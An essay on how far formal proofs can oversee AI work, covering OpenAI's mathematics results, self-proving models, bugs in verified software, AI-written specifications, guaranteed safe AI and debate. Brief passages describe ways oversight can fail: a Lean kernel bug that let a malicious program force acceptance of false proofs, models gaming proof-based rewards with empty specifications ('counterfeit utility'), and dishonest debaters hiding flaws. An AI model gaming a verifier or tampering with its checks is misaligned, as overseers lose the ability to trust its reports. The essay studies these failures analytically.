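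In *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A computer has checked the proof, so the dispute is over who found the approach, which the check can't show. Finding the approach is a matter of taste, in the sense of knowing which idea will succeed.

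The same thing happened over OpenAI's results in August. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who took responsibility for the results' correctness and said they met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. Critics also wanted OpenAI to follow the field's academic norms, which include crediting earlier work. In October OpenAI promised to improve the citations and explanations in future releases.

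Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about who can be an author. Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, calls for research with industry to follow normal academic standards. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that the declaration reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs its papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

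Credit goes mainly to whoever proves a result first, and this can discourage people from explaining it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes leaving academia to found a startup and then announcing a theorem in a remark on a conference slide. Bessis hoped a younger mathematician would write out the proof, but later realized that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so. OpenAI's release may have removed that incentive for hundreds of problems at once. Someone who turns one of its papers into a clear ten-page argument may add more to human understanding than the paper did, and still get less credit than the first solver of a minor problem.

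Bessis also describes a theorem that takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. If the right preliminaries make a theorem easy to prove, much of the contribution lies in setting them up, and a kernel cannot check whether a definition is the right one. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

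In a response paired with Nguyen's, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medalists that understanding matters most but blames mathematicians for rewarding something else. Universities judge young researchers by their publication lists, counting papers and citations. Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing what institutions chose to reward. If universities don't change what they reward, AI could greatly increase the marginal value of explaining proofs and posing problems without changing who gets hired.

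Formal proof could weaken one traditional source of reward in mathematics, a reputation for careful work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which mathematicians can't check every result they need and so rely on authors they know or journals they trust. A result with a good certificate is safe to use wherever it appears, so an unknown author's theorem becomes as usable as a famous author's.

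### What carries over to other fields

A high failure rate is acceptable in mathematics because finished work can be checked so reliably. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. Suppose an AI system wrote 4,000 staffing plans for hospitals and 372 were good. If a checker passed every good plan and 5% of the 3,628 bad ones, it would accept about 181 bad plans, and a third of the accepted plans would be bad. Generating many attempts works only if the checker rejects nearly all the bad ones, and staffing plans are usually checked by a manager, whose judgment is less reliable than a mathematical check.

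A computer checked 17 million lines in less than half an hour, but the hospital must wait two years to count resignations. A theorem also stays true once it is proved, as djbinder points out, whereas a staffing plan that worked last year can fail if the local job market changes.

The sciences have the further problem of connecting a formal claim to the world. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent years talking to biologists, writes that their intuition for setting up an experiment "feels like witchcraft". A program can confirm that a biologist calculated an average correctly, but not that the experiment measured what the biologist intended. Measuring the wrong thing is the same kind of mistake as including zero in Fermat's theorem, but it is much harder to find because nobody can write down the whole experiment in a formal language.

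Some of AI's skill probably carries over. Most of the October papers had no complete Lean proof, yet OpenAI had withdrawn or repaired few of them in the first days. If that record holds, a model can produce mostly correct work without a complete Lean proof of each result. But experts can check an ordinary written proof line by line, so these papers are much closer to fully checkable work than a two-year staffing plan is.

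The joint-product problem may carry over to other professions best of all, because it doesn't depend on certificates. The Fields medalists expect those professions to face it too, since years of practice have produced skilled people as well as finished work. Catalini and colleagues expect a shortage of experienced checkers, which would be one example. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines this kind of loss on a larger scale, in a future where AI is superhuman at mathematics and the number of papers explodes, but progress stalls. Litt presents this as a scenario to avoid and expects mathematicians to adapt.

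## How far proof-based oversight reaches

Most of OpenAI's October papers had no complete certificate, so experts had to read them. Under proof-based oversight, nobody would have accepted those papers, even the correct ones. The approach therefore requires AI systems that can prove their own work, and it covers only work that someone can state precisely enough to prove.

### Training a model to prove its answers

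*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and then proves to a fixed program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. The verifier may send several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects the proof, an exchange known as an interactive proof. Random questions make this method powerful because a model with a wrong answer can't prepare for them. If each round has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, the claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds.

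Amit and colleagues tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000, a task that needs no questions from the verifier. The model supplies two more whole numbers with its answer as a certificate. For 84 and 30, it should answer 6 and could give −1 and 3 as the certificate. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that total, so no common divisor can be bigger than 6. A model that answered 3 could never pass, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 only gives multiples of 6.

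"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" describes training a small model in two ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier has accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces the ones that pass. The second method works only if the model can already produce some accepted proofs, because it learns nothing from rejected ones.

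| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Answering correctly and proving the answer are different skills. The model trained on plain transcripts got nearly every answer right, but a user who insisted on proof would have had to discard almost two-fifths of its answers.

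In return, the user gets a guarantee about each answer instead of an average. For every question and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, a small number called the soundness error. This bound, which is zero for the divisor task, holds even if the prover has the verifier's code and unlimited computing power.

When δ is above zero, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher or lower than δ, depending on how often the model is right. Suppose δ is 1% and the model can prove 60% of its correct answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, at worst about one accepted answer in 540 is wrong. If it is right only 1% of the time, up to 62% of accepted answers are wrong, which is the same problem as with the 4,000 staffing plans. Requiring answers to pass three independent runs of the same check would cut δ from 1% to one in a million.

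Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task, but they point out that systems that write formal proofs in mathematics also fit their definition, so one verifier such as Lean's can serve a whole field. They also describe the reinforcement learning that AI companies now use on checkable tasks as a version of their second method. But the training method is used more widely than the guarantee, because companies can train with answer keys that users don't have.

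Other researchers have replaced the hand-written verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are trained models, and *Trust but Verify* (2026) has ordinary language models question each other about expert topics. This extends the method to questions that nobody can formalize, but *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that the formal guarantees don't carry over. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) puts a person in the verifier's role and sets limits on how much the person's mistakes can weaken the result, but those limits are useful only if we know how often the person is wrong.

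### Three conditions

An organization can rely on proofs for a piece of work only if it has three things:

1. **A formal specification.** A program must be able to apply it without help.
2. **A certificate short enough to produce.** A proof must exist, and the AI system must be able to find it and write it out.
3. **A cheap, sound verifier.** If checking cost as much as doing the work, the organization could simply redo the work.

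The divisor task meets all three. A claim that no better nursing roster exists meets the first and third, but often fails the second. In theory, interactive proofs with a fast verifier exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including this one. But the prover may take impossibly long, and Gippini Requeijo's solver failed to find a proof in most cases.

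Even a well-tested verifier can fail the third condition. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of anything, including a contradiction. Such programs already had simpler ways to get false proofs accepted, and the bug didn't affect the tool that Lean recommends for checking suspicious proofs. Someone who doesn't trust an AI system should therefore check its proofs in a separate process that the system can't tamper with.

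Deciding whether to fix rosters or raise pay fails the first condition, so better provers and verifiers won't help with it.

### Reach by hours, spending and harm

If proofs cover all of the execution in the roster job, which is a generous assumption, they cover 80 of the original 100 hours. How much of the value they protect, measured by the hospital's spending, depends on the disputed elasticity of substitution, s. After a hundredfold fall in the price of execution, the spending formula gives execution 4% of the cost of a roster at s = 0, 29% at s = 0.5 and 98% at s = 1.5.

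These figures assume that people keep doing the judgment. If AI learns to do that too, at the same low price, execution returns to 80% of spending at any value of s, and proofs can again cover that share. But when AI did only the execution, proofs covered all of its work, and now they would miss the 20% of spending that goes to judgment. AI can learn judgment from managers' past decisions without anyone writing a specification, so it could take over this work from people without the work becoming any easier to check.

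Harm is the third measure. Suppose the specification is right with a probability of 0.8, the execution is right with a probability of 0.9, and a good roster needs both. If the two are independent, the roster is good with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Perfect proofs of execution raise that to only 0.80. Perfect specifications with no proofs would raise it to 0.90. Proofs prevent eight failures in every 28, so if every failure does equal harm, they prevent 29% of the harm. (The match with the spending figure is a coincidence.)

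### Bugs in verified software

Real software supports the idea that proofs move mistakes elsewhere. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent over eight months looking for bugs in three systems that ran across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
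- Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool approve an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications. One specification failed to require that each request take effect exactly once.

They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they looked specifically for them and mature systems without proofs have many bugs there. So the proofs worked as intended. The shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. For example, one server was written as if a single network read would always return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived.

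Most of these bugs were in a few hundred lines of code, where ordinary testing works well. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that catches 13 of the 16. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but a more recent case looks similar. In kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers*, an AI agent ran over 105 million tests on a file-compression program verified in Lean. The agent found no memory flaws in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs, and also found a way to make the compression program stop responding.

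One of the program's main theorems is that compressing a file of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers only files that the program compressed, so it guarantees nothing about a file that an attacker has built to cause trouble.

People easily overestimate what a proof covers. In October 2025, two companies announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, describes the result more narrowly, as "some strong security properties for certain parts" of the system. In another case, the company Cryspen wrote that nobody had found bugs in the verified code of its cryptographic library. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) then reported three bugs in the library, two in the mathematical specification and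 one in a proof. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, so its account is not neutral, but both could be partly right if "the verified code" doesn't include the specification.

### Specifications written by AI

AI could reduce the cost of writing specifications, but it may write the wrong ones. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the original items, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

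A specification can also be missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 short programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those contained any formal condition on the result, and only 1.9% contained one that referred to a separate specification. For the rest, the verifier had proved little more than that the code was well formed and would finish running.

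This shows that a figure like "99% verified" can mean almost nothing. It doesn't show that the model was cutting corners, because the method that Vempaty and colleagues copied uses examples without such promises. Their own system requires every program to refer to a specification, but 11% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. Those failures probably come mostly from weak specifications, although a test can also be wrong.

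Estimates of how well AI writes specifications vary widely. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested six models on 164 problems, and the best scored 28%. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that AI wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8% of 161 problems adapted from that set.

Sosso and colleagues used somewhat newer models, but most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. To pass the test in Yang and colleagues' study, a specification needs a formal proof that it accepts every correct example, and there are 756 examples per problem on average. Even when experts wrote and cross-reviewed specifications for the same problems, only 30% passed with the best model writing the proofs, so the 28% score is close to the experts' result. The 98.8% score may be too high, because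 AI agents judged which specifications were valid and the researchers only inspected the agents' work.

Specifications written by people also did badly in the second study. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the benchmark's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. If half of all specifications are wrong, perfect proofs of execution raise the chance of success from 0.45 to only 0.50. In another 13 cases, the English description had more than one reasonable reading. No program can determine which reading is right because, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out, only the user knows what they intended.

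Another risk is that an AI writing a specification for existing code may copy the code's mistakes into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs and descriptions of what the programs should do. When a specification wrongly approved a faulty program, it was more often because the model had copied the code's mistake than because the specification was too weak. In one comparison, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications with copied mistakes and 12 that were too weak. This is the shared blind spot that Catalini and colleagues warn about, except that here the checker picks up the mistake directly from the work it is checking.

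Amster and colleagues reduce this risk by having one model translate the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. On a set of textbook Dafny programs, this method caught 94.5% of the wrong specifications and accepted 91.7% of the right ones. Dafny had verified all 182 programs with wrong specifications.

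If the method worked that well on the roster example, it would accept about 73 of the 80 right specifications and about one of the 20 wrong ones. Over 98% of accepted specifications would then be right, up from 80% without the method, so with perfect proofs nearly every accepted roster would be good. But planted mistakes in textbook programs are easier to find than a missing rule in a hospital's staffing policy. The method also compares a specification only with the written request, so it would not catch the error if the hospital asked for the wrong thing.

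### When proof becomes the target

A proof requirement could make the unproved part of the work worse. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. Paying more for measured results draws effort away from the unmeasured task.

Suppose a ward manager willingly spends ten hours on a roster and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The manager spends five meeting the written rules and five talking to nurses. The roster's value to the hospital is the product of the two, or 25. When the hospital introduces a bonus for meeting the rules, the manager works 11 hours, all on the rules, and the value falls to 11 × 0 = 0. Holmström and Milgrom show that when an unmeasured task is this essential, it can be best to offer no bonus.

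Training an AI system resembles paying a bonus because both reward measured performance. If the score depends only on certificates, the system gains nothing from qualities that the specification leaves out, and it may sacrifice them to make a proof easier. Catalini and colleagues call the result "counterfeit utility", output that does well on every metric but isn't what anyone wanted. The danger is greatest when the same system writes both the specification and the proof, because the easiest specification to prove is one that requires nothing. The model in Vempaty and colleagues' experiment wasn't trained to exploit this, but the verifier would not have prevented it from doing so.

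The argument depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If AI produces proofs with almost no human effort, the manager doesn't have to give up any conversations with nurses to get them. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another, with strong incentives only in the first. For the roster, the hospital could score the software on proofs and pay a manager a fixed salary to write the specification. This works as long as the software can't edit the specification.

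### Why a narrow reach may still be worth a lot

The calculation of harm assumed that all failures are equally harmful, which is rarely true. Suppose that in 100 projects, 20 have a wrong specification and ten have wrong execution. If a specification mistake costs $10,000 and an execution mistake costs $100,000, the total harm is $1.2 million, and perfect proofs prevent the $1 million that comes from execution, or 83%. If the two costs are swapped, proofs prevent only 5%. In software that protects bank accounts, a coding error can let a thief in, while a badly chosen feature just annoys customers. Execution mistakes could therefore cause most of the harm even if execution is a tiny share of spending.

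A specification mistake, however, recurs wherever the specification is used. If 1,000 hospitals use the same rostering rules, execution mistakes will spoil a few rosters, but a bad rule will affect every hospital at once.

A second reply is that oversight may need only to rule out bad outcomes, which are often easier to specify than good ones. For example, it is easier to write a rule that no nurse may work 20 hours in a row than to define the ideal roster. Computer scientists call a rule that something bad never happens a safety property. A finite record of events is enough to show that a program has broken one.

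*Specula* (2026) shows that these rules can be useful even when AI writes them. Its AI system wrote formal models of 48 complex software systems and rules that those systems should never break. Of these rules, 99.1% were safety properties. The AI system found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers have reported 89 so far, and developers have confirmed 68. Finding bugs is easier than proving that there are none, because a wrong rule can still lead to a real bug, while proving that software follows a wrong rule gives false confidence.

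A useless result can satisfy a safety property, as the empty list did. A roster with no names on it meets a rule against overworking staff, so the hospital has to add a rule for minimum staffing, then perhaps one for skills and one for experience. Each addition brings the specification closer to a definition of a good roster. The reply works best where doing nothing is acceptable, as it is for a program that may refuse a suspicious bank transfer, and less well on a hospital ward, where doing nothing is one of the worst outcomes.

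Proofs can also free people to work on the specification. Suppose a reviewer spends most of the day looking for broken rules. If a verifier takes over that job and the extra hours raise the chance of a correct specification from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance of a good roster rises from 0.72 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 from proofs alone. Gans and Goldfarb describe this focus mechanism. But the hospital might employ fewer reviewers instead, or the reviewer might see the word "verified" and stop checking.

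### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending proofs from software to AI systems that act in the world. Under the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

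Suppose, for example, that a shift needs eight nurses and the software assigns ten. In the world model, each nurse independently has a 5% chance of being absent. The probability of a shortage, meaning three or more absences, is then 1.2%, and anyone can check the calculation. If a flu epidemic raises the absence rate to 15%, the true probability of a shortage rises to 18%. The proof is still valid, but it relies on an absence rate that is no longer accurate.

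Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cautious world models that overstate what could go wrong. With a model that allows for absence rates of up to 15%, the software would assign 12 nurses, reducing the risk of a shortage to at most 2.4%. The hospital then pays for two extra nurses on every shift, including in summer. Even this model fails if absences aren't independent, for instance because nurses catch flu from each other.

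Andrew Dickson makes the general form of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to turn them into strong guarantees about it. Under the proposal, a world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, which partly answers the objection. For example, a model of a bank's payment software can leave out the weather. But a specification such as "don't cause serious harm to people" could depend on almost anything, so the specifications that matter most to people who worry about advanced AI need the most complete models.

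The two sides disagree less about narrow systems with well-understood surroundings, and practical work has focused on them. Dalrymple launched a research program on these ideas at ARIA, a British government research funder, and has since become its technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program now focuses on mathematical tools and on applying them to cybersecurity, because frontier AI has advanced so quickly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* argues that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. In one call for proposals, the program asked researchers to test whether AI can make highly reliable cyber defense practical on a large scale.

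This change doesn't show that the original proposal was wrong, and ARIA still hopes to reach science, engineering and infrastructure. But the three conditions are easiest to meet in software, because much of a program's "world" consists of other programs, which people can describe exactly. The shim bugs show that people still make mistakes in those descriptions.

### What covers the rest

Human review is the only check that lets people notice they asked for the wrong thing, but it is slow and unreliable. Researchers often disagreed in *TASTE*, and people had missed errors in half of the reference specifications that Sosso and colleagues audited. Review works better when the reviewer has less to read. A manager can read two pages of rostering rules far more carefully than 1,600 finished rosters a day, and a verifier can then check every roster against those rules.

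Debate is a way to oversee AI systems with limited human attention. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a person decides who is right. The person has to check only the few points on which the two sides still disagree, rather than the whole argument. In theory, this lets a weak judge settle very hard questions, including ones that depend on human opinion.

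Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that for debate to work, the two systems must be equally capable, one of them must be truthful, and refuting a lie must be easier than telling one. A dishonest debater may build an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. If both systems have the same training, they might share a mistake and never argue about it. Debate is strong in theory, but its strength in practice depends on assumptions that are hard to verify.

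Chen and colleagues look for a method that needs only one AI system. Ordinary interactive proofs don't work when a task depends on human opinions, because a verifier can't calculate what a person would say. Other researchers have shown that no efficient method can handle every such task. For example, if the result depends on each of a million opinions, someone has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues get around this for tasks whose result stays the same when a small share of the opinions are wrong. Suppose the result can tolerate errors in up to 5% of the opinions, and a person checks 90 of them at random. If more than 5% are wrong, the chance that the person finds no errors is less than 0.95^90, or about 1%. Checking 90 is enough whether the AI system relied on a thousand opinions or a million. The full method also has to prove that the system asked the right questions and combined the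 answers correctly.

Their own example of a task that needs oversight, writing a long legal contract, shows how demanding this condition is. One bad clause can ruin a contract, so finding 90 good clauses in a contract of 1,000 is little evidence that the other 910 are good. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people about each clause and taking the majority view. That removes careless mistakes but not mistakes that most lawyers would make. Where the condition does hold, the method guarantees that the result follows from what people would say, which is as close as proofs come to covering judgment.

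Scoring guides are the cheapest option and the easiest to game. Once training rewards a high score, a guide has the same problem as the manager's bonus, in addition to the AI judge's weaknesses. A guide is therefore better for choosing which rosters a person should review than for approving rosters.

A hospital can test its scoring guide against slow outcomes, such as whether wards with high-scoring rosters lose fewer nurses over the next two years. If they don't, the guide gives high scores for the wrong things. In those two years, a company serving thousands of wards would have used the guide on more than a million rosters.
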